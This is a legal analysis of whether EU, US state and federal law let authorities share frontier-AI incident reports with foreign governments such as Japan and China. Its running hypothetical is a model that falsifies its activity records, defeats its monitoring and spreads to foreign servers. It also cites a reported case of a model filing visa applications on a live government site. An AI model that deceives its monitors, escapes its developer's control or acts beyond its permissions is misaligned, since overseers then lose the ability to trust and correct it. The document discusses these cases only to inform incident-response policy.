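Under paragraph 4, the first three paragraphs "shall not affect the rights or obligations" of the Commission, the member states and their authorities concerning "the exchange of information and the dissemination of warnings". It expressly includes "cross-border cooperation" but does not specify whether this extends to countries outside the Union.

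On a broad reading, the AI Office could already use this provision to warn Japan. Paragraph 1 imposes the duty of secrecy, and paragraph 4 lifts it for warnings. If the legislature had wanted to limit warnings to the member states, it could easily have said so. Paragraph 5 would not prevent such a warning because it regulates the exchange of "confidential information", and a warning may contain none.

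On a narrow reading, paragraph 4 gives an authority no new right to share information. It only preserves rights and obligations created by other laws, and the obvious examples are those under the EU's internal alert systems. Recital 167, the part of the Act's preamble that explains Article 78, refers to cooperation between authorities "on Union and national level" and does not mention third countries. The conditions in paragraph 5 would also be pointless if an authority could avoid them by calling its message a warning.

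Paragraph 4 preserves powers and does not create them, so the narrow reading is correct on that point. But some powers to warn third countries already exist. Member states conduct their own foreign relations, and under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union the Commission represents the Union abroad, except in foreign and security policy. The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 lets the Commission exchange information about dangerous consumer products with foreign authorities, including in one-off cases, subject to confidentiality safeguards. If international law obliges a state to warn other states, as it obliged Albania in the *Corfu Channel* case, that duty is also an obligation concerning "the dissemination of warnings".

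Paragraph 5 weighs strongly against sending a full report under paragraph 4, but much less against sending a two-sentence alert. The most sensible way to read the two paragraphs together is that an authority with a power to warn may send an alert without confidential details, but needs an arrangement to send anything more. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

The choice between readings matters most when an authority cannot write a useful warning without confidential information. Suppose an operator could detect the model only by a particular pattern in its own records, and the authority knew the pattern only from the developer's report. On the broad reading, the authority could include the pattern because paragraph 4 lifts the duty of secrecy for the whole warning. A cautious official would leave it out, and the recipient would then know about the danger but be unable to detect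 the model.

### The conditions for sharing with a third country

Under paragraph 5, the Commission and the member states "may exchange" confidential information with certain foreign authorities. The word "may" makes the exchange optional, so Japan, for example, could not demand a report even if it met every condition.

The exchange must be "necessary", but the paragraph does not state for what. The natural reading is that the recipient must need the information to protect people from the danger. A stricter reading would require the exchange to help the EU enforce its own Act. The AI Office could then send a report to Japan to obtain evidence, but not to help Japan protect its own people. On either reading, the full report is not necessary if a summary would be enough.

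The exchange must also comply with "relevant provisions of international and trade agreements". One is the EU–Japan Economic Partnership Agreement, whose amended rules on cross-border data flows have applied since 1 July 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Another is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires members to protect undisclosed business information. A developer would probably invoke the WTO agreement if the recipient government owned or favoured one of the developer's competitors. The Cyber Resilience Act has a nearly identical sharing clause, but it doesn't require compliance with international and trade agreements.

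### Who counts as a regulatory authority

The recipient must be one of the "regulatory authorities of third countries", a phrase the Act does not define. A foreign ministry would probably not qualify, because it does not regulate AI companies. It could perhaps deliver a sealed report to the regulator if the confidentiality arrangement also covered the ministry.

A security agency is a regulator in the ordinary sense if it sets and enforces cybersecurity rules for companies, but not if it only gathers intelligence. The Cyber Resilience Act allows exchanges with "relevant authorities of third countries", which could include both kinds of agency. The EU adopted that law and the AI Act in the same year, so a court might well treat the different wording as deliberate.

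The word "regulatory" in paragraph 5 may exclude the bodies best able to understand an AI incident. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which has an overlapping mandate but is not a regulator. The paper describes incident reporting as a good subject for information-sharing between the two, but recognises that confidentiality may require some separation. If "regulatory" means having power to regulate, paragraph 5 would not let the AI Office send the institute a confidential report. The AI Office could argue that the word covers any public body that a government has put in charge of AI safety, but that would stretch its meaning.

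An international body does not qualify, because it is not an authority "of" a third country. The word "multilateral" in paragraph 5 describes the confidentiality arrangement, so several national regulators could join one arrangement, but the reports would still go to those regulators. This could become a practical problem because Finland and Norway are leading an appeal for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty more countries have signed it and the EU supports it, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. As the Act stands, the AI Office could send such a body statistics and warnings without confidential details, but not the reports themselves.

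The EU may be able to get around this restriction for high-risk systems. Its general market surveillance regulation, which also applies to AI systems, lets the Commission exchange information with foreign regulators and international organisations if the Union has concluded a formal agreement with them. Such an agreement takes far longer to conclude than an administrative arrangement between two agencies.

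### What a confidentiality arrangement has to do

The last condition is a confidentiality arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". Paragraph 5 does not prescribe its form or length, so two authorities that trust each other might settle the terms in an exchange of letters within days of an incident.

However, the arrangement must guarantee adequate confidentiality, so a vague promise would be risky. The arrangement should at least limit who may read the report and what they may use it for, explain how the recipient would answer a public-records request, and give the originator control over further sharing. If another part of the recipient's government could still demand the report, confidentiality would hardly be adequate.

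The Commission must also stay within its own powers. In *France v Commission* (1994), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's signature of a competition agreement with the United States because only the Council, which represents the member states, could conclude such a binding agreement. Paragraph 5 expressly allows the Commission to conclude confidentiality arrangements, but a member state might still challenge one that contained binding international commitments. A non-binding arrangement avoids that problem, but it is harder to show that it guarantees confidentiality.

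Member states may also conclude arrangements. It is less clear whether an arrangement concluded by the Commission would also let a Spanish authority send reports, so each arrangement should name every authority that may use it.

Intelligence services may not need to rely on paragraph 5, since the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. A French service that detected the model through its own work could tell its Japanese counterpart. If the French service learned of the incident from a report to the AI Office, the developer could object that the duty of secrecy still applied to the information.

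### The treaty duty of professional secrecy

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bars Commission officials, including those in the AI Office, from disclosing "information of the kind covered by the obligation of professional secrecy", even after they leave their posts. This includes information about companies and their business relations. Article 78(4) of the AI Act can lift the secrecy duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 of that article for warnings, but it cannot lift the treaty duty, because the treaty ranks above the Act.

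In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (2006), the EU's General Court held that the treaty duty of confidentiality covers information only if few people know it, disclosure could seriously harm the company that supplied it or someone else, and the interest that disclosure could harm deserves protection. A general warning that a frontier model falsifies its activity records might not cause serious harm, particularly if it leaves out the company's name, but a description of the company's monitoring system very likely would.

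The Court of Justice has also given companies a chance to object. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), the Commission had given a company's documents to a competitor that had complained about the company. The Court held that before the Commission discloses possible business secrets, it must hear the company, give reasons for its decision and allow the company time to sue. The Court required similar steps in *SEP* (1994), where the Commission wanted to send a company's gas contract to the Dutch authorities while the Dutch state part-owned a rival supplier. An AI developer could argue for the same protection if the AI Office proposed to send the developer's incident report to a government with a stake in a competing AI company.

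Those were competition cases, and a court might accept a quicker procedure when a model is spreading through foreign servers. Even so, the case law gives the AI Office a practical reason to remove business secrets before sending anything. The Office then has much less to dispute with the developer and can send the warning the same day.

Article 339 binds only people who work for the Union's institutions, so it does not cover national officials. A Spanish official has to follow Article 78 and Spain's own secrecy rules, which may carry different penalties from those in another member state.

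### Sending personal data abroad

An incident report can contain personal data, such as the name of the engineer who found the problem. It may also list the IP addresses of computers the model reached, and the Court of Justice held in *Breyer* (2016) that such an address can be personal data. The Omnibus rewrote Article 2(7) of the Act to confirm that EU data-protection law applies to personal data that authorities and companies process under the Act. National authorities generally follow the General Data Protection Regulation, and the Commission follows a parallel regulation for EU institutions.

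An authority can send personal data abroad most easily when the Commission has formally found that the destination country protects such data adequately. The country must offer substantially the same protection as the EU, a test known as "essential equivalence" (Atlantic Council, 2026). Confidentiality under paragraph 5 is a separate question, because a country could protect personal data well and still have a public-records law that exposed trade secrets.

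Japan has an adequacy decision, but it does not cover the public sector. In May 2026, the two sides confirmed their intention to "intensify the talks" on extending it, according to the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026). China has no adequacy decision. Where no adequacy decision applies, an authority can rely on a legally binding instrument with the recipient, or on an exception for transfers necessary for important reasons of public interest. The exception might cover one urgent warning but would be a poor basis for routine exchanges.

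In most cases the authority can avoid the problem by deleting the personal data. A Japanese operator does not need the engineer's name, but it may need the addresses of the affected machines, and the public-interest exception would be useful for sharing those.

### Arrangements the EU already has

In May 2025, the EU and Japan were "working towards signing" an AI arrangement, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That September, the AI Office was exploring an arrangement with Japan's AI Safety Institute, according to *EU aims to strengthen cooperation with Japan on AI, digital regulations* (Sakamaki, 2025). In the May 2026 joint statement, the EU and Japan reaffirmed their commitment to sign a Cooperation Arrangement on AI research, innovation and safety, but neither has announced a signature since. The published description does not mention incident reports,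 so even a signed arrangement might not satisfy paragraph 5.

Singapore has had an arrangement with the EU since November 2024. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists the AI Office and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority among the participants. The Singaporean authority regulates telecommunications and media, so it is more likely to qualify as a "regulatory authority" than most AI institutes. But the announced exchange covers expertise and best practices, and the announcement contains no promise to protect confidential reports.

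The EU has many other AI partners. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) maps its cooperation with twelve countries, including research, commercial partnerships and government agreements. Joint research can build the trust an arrangement needs, but it does not meet the condition in paragraph 5.

The Commission can conclude such arrangements when it wants to. On 5 May 2026, the day of the joint statement, its digital department signed an arrangement with Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications to exchange information on illegal online content, according to the ministry's *Signing of a Cooperation Arrangement* (2026). The two sides also decided to make more practical use of an "Early Warning Mechanism" for semiconductor supply disruptions, which builds on a 2023 administrative arrangement. An AI incident channel between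 the EU and Japan could copy that structure, though details of a dangerous model are more sensitive than news of a chip shortage.

The Commission has longer experience sharing information about product safety. Since 2006, it has sent Chinese authorities information about dangerous consumer products made in China so that they can trace the manufacturers. In 2018, it signed an arrangement with Canada's health department to exchange product-safety information, building on the EU–Canada trade agreement. Through these channels, the Commission can warn a third country without publishing everything it knows. But the products involved are usually ones that anyone can buy and inspect, while only the developer may be able to examine an unreleased AI model.

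Cybersecurity law provides fewer precedents for the Commission itself. The confidentiality article in the Cyber Resilience Act applies only from 11 December 2027. The EU's cybersecurity agency signed a working arrangement with its American counterpart in 2023. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, lets national emergency response teams exchange information with teams in third countries. Those teams could pass on the addresses of compromised servers, which they routinely handle. If the information came from an AI incident report, the authority that gave it to them would still have to justify that disclosure under Article 78.

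### The hypothetical case in Japan and China

Suppose the Californian company has reported its deceptive model to the AI Office, though whether the Act requires this is arguable. The AI Office wants to tell Japan and China that the model has reached servers in their countries. The table applies the conditions of paragraph 5 to the full report.

| Condition | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Doubtful, if a summary would let operators find the model | The same |
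| Consistent with international and trade agreements | Probably | Less certain, if the report could reach a competitor of the developer |
| Regulatory authority | A ministry with supervisory powers might qualify; the AI Safety Institute probably would not | The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI services |
| Confidentiality arrangement | None known for AI incidents | None known for AI incidents |
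| Adequate confidentiality | Probably achievable | Hard to show |

Paragraph 5 does not allow the full report to go to Japan or China because neither has the required arrangement. That could change quickly for Japan if it signed the planned text with the EU and the text included confidentiality rules for incident reports. It is clearer which regulator would receive the report in China, but the AI Office would have to be satisfied that other parts of the Chinese state could not obtain it.

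The AI Office could still send Japan a short warning. It might name the affected servers and advise their operators not to trust the servers' activity logs, because the model falsifies them. The AI Office's strongest legal argument is that such a warning contains no confidential information, and it could cite paragraph 4 as further support. If the server addresses came only from the developer's report, the AI Office should ask the developer for consent to include them. If the developer refused, the AI Office would have to either rely on the broad reading of paragraph 4 or send a vaguer warning.

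The same message could lawfully go to China, since neither paragraph 4 nor the duty of secrecy distinguishes between friendly and rival states. But paragraph 1 protects security interests, so the AI Office would have good reason to leave out how the model defeated its monitoring, which a rival could use to attack other companies' systems. Chinese operators would not need that explanation to take the servers offline and preserve the disks for examination.

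## May California, New York or Illinois send a report to a foreign government?

New York is probably allowed to send an incident report to a foreign government, while California and Illinois probably are not. These answers are inferences, because none of the three laws mentions foreign governments. All three states may send the report to the US federal government, and all three can probably warn a foreign government in their own words.

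### The three sharing clauses

Under section 22757.13(e) of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" reports to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". The Illinois General Assembly adopted almost the same list. In the New York text published by the State Senate, the office within the Department of Financial Services may transmit reports to "other governmental entities at their discretion". "Their" is probably a slip for "its", since otherwise the recipients would decide what the office sends them.

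| | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General; emergency management agency | The office within the Department of Financial Services |
| To whom | Legislature, Governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, "appropriate State agencies" | "Other governmental entities" |
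| What, besides incident reports | Whistleblowers' reports | Nothing | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| Trade secrets and security | "Shall strongly consider" | "Shall strongly consider" | "May consider, at its discretion" |

New York's different wording looks deliberate. The RAISE Act copies California's text directly in many places (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so its drafters knew California's list and replaced it.

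All three clauses allow sharing but do not require it. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's incident reports "will be shared" with legislators and the Governor, possibly with redactions, but the law lets the office withhold every report.

### Does California's list exclude everyone else?

A company that wanted to keep its report from the Japanese government would begin with the old rule of interpretation that when a statute lists some things, it excludes the things it leaves out. The rule is especially strong here because a state agency has only the powers that the law gives it. If the Office of Emergency Services could already send reports to anyone, the Legislature had no need to list recipients. State legislatures have also expressly included foreign authorities in other laws. Insurance laws in California and other states, for example, let the insurance regulator share confidential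 documents with international regulators that agree to protect them.

The argument is stronger in Illinois because the same Act uses New York's broader phrase elsewhere. Section 18 requires each large developer to name a contact person for inquiries from "the Agency or other governmental entities", but section 15 uses a list instead. Courts usually presume that such a difference within one statute is intentional.

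The counter-argument is that "may transmit" grants permission without forbidding anything. Other California laws impose secrecy explicitly. The tax code, for example, makes it a crime for officials to disclose a taxpayer's income, but SB 53 has no comparable provision. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that a list excludes other things only if it is fair to suppose that the drafters considered them and meant to leave them out. It is far from clear that SB 53's drafters considered foreign governments.

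Treating the list as exhaustive would also, oddly, bar the office from showing the Governor large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, because California's clause doesn't cover them. Officials could also point to the law's purpose. An analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly describes the reporting mechanism as a way to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". It may be impossible to address an incident on Japanese servers without telling Japan.

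The company has the better argument about the full report. The clause allows transfers only to "appropriate" state agencies, so it restricts sharing even within California's government. The Legislature is unlikely to have done that while leaving transfers to foreign governments unrestricted.

A warning that the office writes itself is different, because the clause covers "reports of critical safety incidents". The provision on annual statistics, two subdivisions later, refers instead to "information about critical safety incidents". The Legislature distinguished a report from the information in it and restricted only the report. This argument weakens as a warning gets closer to the developer's own text, and an email that pasted in the developer's account would effectively be a report.

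The clause also restricts only the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services. It does not cover a county sheriff who receives an urgent 24-hour disclosure, or the Governor, who may receive a report and is free under the clause to share it. California's governors already deal directly with foreign governments, and the state signed a memorandum on climate cooperation with Japan in 2022. The office could therefore give a report to the Governor, who could pass it to Japan's government. A court might well treat this as evasion if it was the plan from the start.

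### What are "other governmental entities"?

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, defines sixteen terms but not "governmental entity". In ordinary English, the phrase includes a Japanese ministry. The factors the office may weigh also support a broad meaning. They include "potential ongoing risks", "legal or regulatory obligations" and the need to coordinate with "other governmental agencies or other entities", and the list is "without limitation".

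There are several reasons to think that the phrase covers only American authorities:

- The Act uses it again for the contact person whom each large developer must name to receive inquiries. The legislature can hardly have wanted companies to keep someone on hand for every ministry in the world.
- A report sent to another governmental entity remains exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, which would mean little in Tokyo.
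- The department that houses the office also regulates insurance, and New York's insurance law expressly mentions international regulators.
- In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a federal gun law about people convicted "in any court" covered only American courts, because legislatures generally have domestic matters in mind.

The argument from freedom of information would also exclude the federal government, which is clearly a governmental entity, because New York's law doesn't bind federal agencies either. The Supreme Court has not always limited general words to domestic bodies. In *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978), it held that a foreign government was a "person" who could sue under US antitrust law. Neither decision binds a New York court interpreting a New York statute.

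Published commentary has discussed only American recipients. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) paraphrases the clause as allowing sharing with "other governmental agencies", including the state's Attorney General, and does not mention foreign ones. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that the office could send reports to other US states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If that is right, the phrase covers agencies outside New York's own government, and nothing in the wording limits it to agencies in the United States.

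The broader meaning is more convincing because New York's legislature replaced a closed list with a general phrase and left the choice to the office, and a court would have to add a word to the statute to confine it to American entities. An international organisation would be a harder case. Governments create and run such bodies, but it is arguable whether that makes the bodies themselves "governmental".

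The office could reduce the doubt by adopting a regulation that defines the phrase and sets conditions for foreign recipients. Section 1429 (reproduced on Public.Law) authorises it to adopt regulations that implement the Act. The regulation would not bind the courts, since New York's highest court held in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual* (1980) that judges need not defer to an agency on a pure question of statutory meaning. But officials would be in a much better position following a published rule than improvising during an emergency.

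Section 1429 also lets the office consider new reporting requirements on "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The comma after "information" may be a mistake. Without it, the phrase would describe plans for sharing information after an incident, and the office could require developers to explain in advance whom they would warn abroad. With the comma, it is unclear what would be shared under the plans.

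No public rule yet covers foreign recipients, and New York's AI oversight office is very new. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office, now called DIGIT, opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

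The New York Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, has more experience with foreign authorities. It licenses the New York branches of many foreign banks, so it is in regular contact with their home supervisors, and in 2025 it began a staff exchange with the Bank of England. Those relationships concern financial supervision, and the department has announced no agreement on AI incidents. Still, its lawyers are familiar with confidentiality arrangements, while those at an emergency agency may not be.

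### How much weight do trade secrets get?

In California and Illinois, officials "shall strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security "when transmitting reports". They must weigh these risks but may still send the report. Forwarding a report without reading it would breach this duty, and the developer could ask a court to order the office to reconsider, but the report would already have been sent.

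The duty also covers recipients who are not on the list. If a court decided that California could send reports abroad, officials would still have to consider these risks. A transfer to a foreign government would usually raise more of them than a transfer to the Governor. A careful office would keep a short written record of its reasons and remove from the report whatever the recipient didn't need.

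New York's office "may consider, at its discretion" the same four risks. That wording does not require the office to consider them, though a court could still overturn an arbitrary decision. The looser standard makes a quick warning easier to send but gives the developer less to rely on in court.

Public safety can be a reason to share a report as well as to withhold it. For example, withholding a report is also risky if a model that falsifies its records is spreading between servers. New York's clause refers to the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate, but the California and Illinois clauses don't mention the benefits of sharing. A California official who wanted to justify sending a report abroad would have to argue that the benefits fall under "public safety" or "national security".

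### Would sending a report abroad make it public?

California's Office of Emergency Services can lose a public-records exemption by disclosing a record selectively. Under section 7921.505 of the Government Code, an agency that discloses an exempt record "to a member of the public" waives several named exemptions and those in "other similar provisions of law", which probably include the one in SB 53. The office could then no longer use that exemption to refuse a journalist's or competitor's request for the record.

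The Public Records Act defines a "member of the public" as any person except a federal, state or local agency official acting in that role. A Japanese official works for none of these agencies, so on the literal wording the official is a member of the public, as a journalist is. Nobody would ordinarily describe a foreign ministry that way, and a court might find the reading absurd, but the office shouldn't rely on that to protect a developer's secrets.

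The section has an exception for disclosure to "a governmental agency that agrees to treat the disclosed material as confidential". The exception isn't limited to American agencies. The head of the receiving agency must authorise in writing each person who may see the material, and the agency may use the information only for purposes "consistent with existing law". A short letter from the Japanese ministry could meet these conditions if it arrived before the office sent the report. The exception prevents a waiver but gives the office no power to send the report, so the closed list is still a problem.

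Sending a report to Washington causes no waiver, because the definition of a member of the public excludes federal officials.

A warning in the office's own words might have to be disclosed to the public. SB 53 exempts reports "submitted to" the Office of Emergency Services from public disclosure, but the office wrote the warning itself. The argument that the sharing clause doesn't cover the warning therefore also implies that the exemption doesn't. To withhold it, the office would have to rely on another exemption, such as the general one for records where the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. It would be prudent to write every warning on the assumption that it may become public.

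In New York, a report keeps its exemption when the office sends it to "another governmental entity." Whether this protects a report sent to Japan depends on the same disputed phrase. If a Japanese ministry is a governmental entity, New York may send it the report and the exemption survives. Otherwise, the office has neither authority for the transfer nor express protection for the report. Illinois exempts the incident reports that developers file with its emergency agency or Attorney General, but its Act has no rule on waiver, so officials there would be wise to get the same written promise that California requires.

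### What the US Constitution allows a state to do abroad

Even a state law that clearly allowed foreign sharing would have to comply with the US Constitution, which leaves foreign relations mainly to the federal government. Article I, section 10 forbids states to make treaties. Under the Compact Clause, they also need the consent of Congress for any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power.

Sending a warning to a foreign government is not an agreement, but a confidentiality arrangement might be. This makes California's position difficult, because its records law calls for a promise from the recipient and the Constitution restricts the promises a state may exchange with a foreign government. Taken literally, the Compact Clause would cover even a letter about who may read a report. In *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840), four of the eight justices who took part thought an informal understanding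 to hand over a fugitive to Canada was enough to violate the clause.

Courts have since read the clause more narrowly. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court confirmed that states need Congress's consent only for agreements that would increase their power at the expense of federal supremacy. That case concerned an agreement among states, but in 2020 a federal district court used similar reasoning to uphold California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets. A promise by Japan to keep a document confidential is much more modest than a shared carbon market, since it doesn't bind California to anything.

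Congress can also remove the doubt by consenting. In 1998 it approved an arrangement under which Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington cooperate with British Columbia and the Yukon in emergencies. Consent takes time, so it would help with a standing arrangement but not with a single incident.

A state can intrude on foreign affairs even without making an agreement with a foreign government. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law that led state judges to examine how communist governments treated property and individual rights. The Court objected that state officials were passing judgment on foreign regimes. An office that sent a report to Japan but refused the same report to China because it distrusted the Chinese government would be making a similar judgment. The sharing clauses encourage such judgments because they direct officials to consider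 national security. However, courts have applied *Zschernig* sparingly, and sending an occasional technical warning involves far less scrutiny of foreign governments than the Oregon law did. The legal risk would grow if a state published a list of trusted and distrusted countries.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the more serious obstacle to warning China. California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families collect unpaid claims. The President had negotiated agreements with Germany and other countries to settle those claims differently. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that California could not enforce its law because it interfered with the President's policy.

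The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to establish in September 2026 could have the same effect. A separate message from California might undercut a federal effort to control what China learns and when. But *Garamendi* depended on a clear conflict with an established federal policy, and the September statements contain no rules for the channel that California could contradict. Once the federal government publishes such rules, or asks the state to stay quiet about an incident, a direct warning becomes much harder to defend.

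The constitutional cases are about states' dealings with foreign governments, so they don't prevent a state from warning its own residents. The Office of Emergency Services could publish an alert for companies in California, and officials in Tokyo and Beijing could read it too. The alert can contain only limited detail, because people who wanted to exploit a weakness it described could also read it.

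### Sending the report through Washington

California and Illinois both list "the federal government" as a recipient, and New York's phrase plainly includes it. Sending a report through the federal government avoids nearly all the problems above. California and Illinois expressly allow the transfer, it causes no waiver in California, and the federal government routinely conducts foreign relations.

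The clauses don't specify which federal agency should receive the report, and they attach no originator control, so California has no statutory right to decide where the report goes next, though it could ask for a promise before sending it. Federal law determines what the receiving agency may do with the report, including whether it may pass it to Japan. California could enclose a letter asking the federal government to warn Japan, but it could not compel a warning and might never learn whether one was given.

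Some reports may never reach the state, because all three laws allow a developer to follow a federal reporting standard instead if the state has designated it as "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own requirements. The federal standard need not provide for any report to the state. It can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document. If a developer opts in to guidance that is voluntary at federal level, the guidance becomes binding on that developer, because failing to meet it violates the state law.

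The consequences for onward sharing differ:

- In California, the federal agency could be the only authority with a copy, so federal confidentiality rules would decide the matter.
- Illinois could end up in the same position, but its conditions are harder to meet. The federal standard must also require independent audits substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. Until one does, developers must keep reporting to Illinois.
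- New York requires developers to send its office a copy at the same time as they report to federal authorities. The office could share that copy under its own clause, even if federal rules prevented the federal agency from sharing the original.

New York's rule thus preserves a second way for reports to reach foreign governments, and the federal government might object if it had decided against warning them. Such a dispute would be close to *Garamendi*.

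Congress could realistically adopt an equivalent federal standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the core elements of the state laws as inspiration for a possible federal bill. Congress could also displace the state laws entirely. A draft bill in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft under negotiation in the Senate in September would also override state AI laws. Neither has become law. If either did, it could replace the state reporting duties with a federal one or leave developers with no agency to report to.

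### What a foreign government could learn from the annual reports

California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports. SB 53's public-records exemption doesn't cover the report, so a foreign embassy could ask for a copy like anyone else, and no official would have to decide whether to share it.

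California's report only has to contain anonymised statistics. The New York and Illinois reports must also include whatever the authority "deems relevant to frontier model safety". New York could therefore report, for example, that frontier models have begun to falsify activity records, and describe in general terms how operators might detect this. None of the three laws requires the reports to name the countries an incident affected.

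The required omissions cover only "the national security of the United States". Nothing protects the security of other countries, so a state could publish a detail that was harmless to the United States but damaging to Japan.

A reader abroad could also compare the three states' reports to narrow down which company had an incident, because the states define a critical safety incident the same way and regulate many of the same developers. If New York reported one fewer incident than Illinois, the missing one might involve a model with no connection to New York, which would rule out many companies.

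### The hypothetical case under the state laws

Suppose the Californian company discovers on Monday 1 February 2027 that its unreleased model has been falsifying its records and has reached servers in Japan and China. The company must report to California by 16 February. Illinois's 72-hour deadline is Thursday 4 February. Its reporting section covers any critical safety incident involving one of the developer's frontier models and does not require the model to operate in Illinois. The company might object that a state cannot regulate events that took place entirely elsewhere.

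New York has the most generous sharing clause, but it may not receive the report. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". It doesn't cover a model that the company uses only at its Californian offices and data centres. If some of the engineers who develop the model work in Manhattan, the Act probably applies, in which case the company must also report to New York by 4 February.

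In that event, New York's office could send the full report to Japan's government. It should first get a written promise of confidentiality and remove what Japan doesn't need, even though the Act requires neither step. The office would be relying on an undefined phrase that no court has interpreted, so sending less would also give the company less to sue over.

California and Illinois should not send the full report to Japan. Either state could instead write a warning that a frontier model has reached servers in Japan and that operators should not trust the activity logs on those machines. If the company named the affected servers, the state could also pass on their addresses, preferably with the company's consent.

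But the company may not have mentioned Japan, because none of the states' forms includes a question about where an incident had its effects. Ziosi and colleagues write that California has yet to decide how it will sort and prioritise incoming reports. They also expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. The Office of Emergency Services could routinely ask each developer whether the incident affected systems abroad. It cannot compel an answer under SB 53, though most companies would find it hard to justify refusing. The office could also encourage the company to warn the Japanese operators itself, since the sharing clauses restrict only the authorities.

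The statutes treat China the same way, because neither the lists nor New York's phrase distinguishes between countries. But a state's constitutional position is weaker here, because the federal government has agreed to set up its own channel with China for this kind of event and may have reasons for timing or wording a message that a state office doesn't know about. California should therefore send the report to the federal government at once, with a note that the model has reached Chinese servers, and let the federal government contact China.

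## What may the US federal government do with a report it holds?

The US federal government may warn a foreign government about an AI incident in its own words if the warning reveals no company's confidential information. It would probably need the developer's consent to send the full incident report, or a legal authorisation that the US–China channel does not provide. The main obstacle is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that applies to officials in every federal agency.

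The federal government would run any channel for sharing incident reports with the Chinese or Japanese government, but its officials see a report only if a state forwards it or the developer submits it voluntarily.

### Is there a federal duty to report?

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a duty to report AI incidents. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 30 November 2026), no federal law clearly requires companies to report "breakouts", in which a model escapes its developer's controls. One House bill from June would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026). Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one with incident-reporting rules, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills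 Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The more ambitious SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would override stronger state laws, so California would keep receiving its own reports.

The administration nevertheless describes reporting as compulsory. In October, Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's live website. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process "is not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force cited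 no statute and set no penalty. A press statement cannot impose a legal duty on a private company, though a company that wants federal contracts may comply anyway. In November, the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months if companies report voluntarily, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

A President might be able to create a reporting duty without a new law. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply, to order developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If a company asks for information collected under the Act to be kept confidential, the government may not disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national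 defence. The power to collect this information expires unless Congress renews it.

### What a voluntary report might contain

A voluntary federal report could be much more detailed than the reports California requires. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is the signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency. Their ten voluntary practices include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly.

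The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. The hypothetical Californian model clearly fits this definition, because it falsified the records its monitors relied on. Unlike the state laws, the definition does not require anyone to show death, injury or a materially increased catastrophic risk. The examples in the announcement by NSA (2026) include agents that exploit vulnerabilities to get into other systems, which may be how the model reached the servers in Japan and China.

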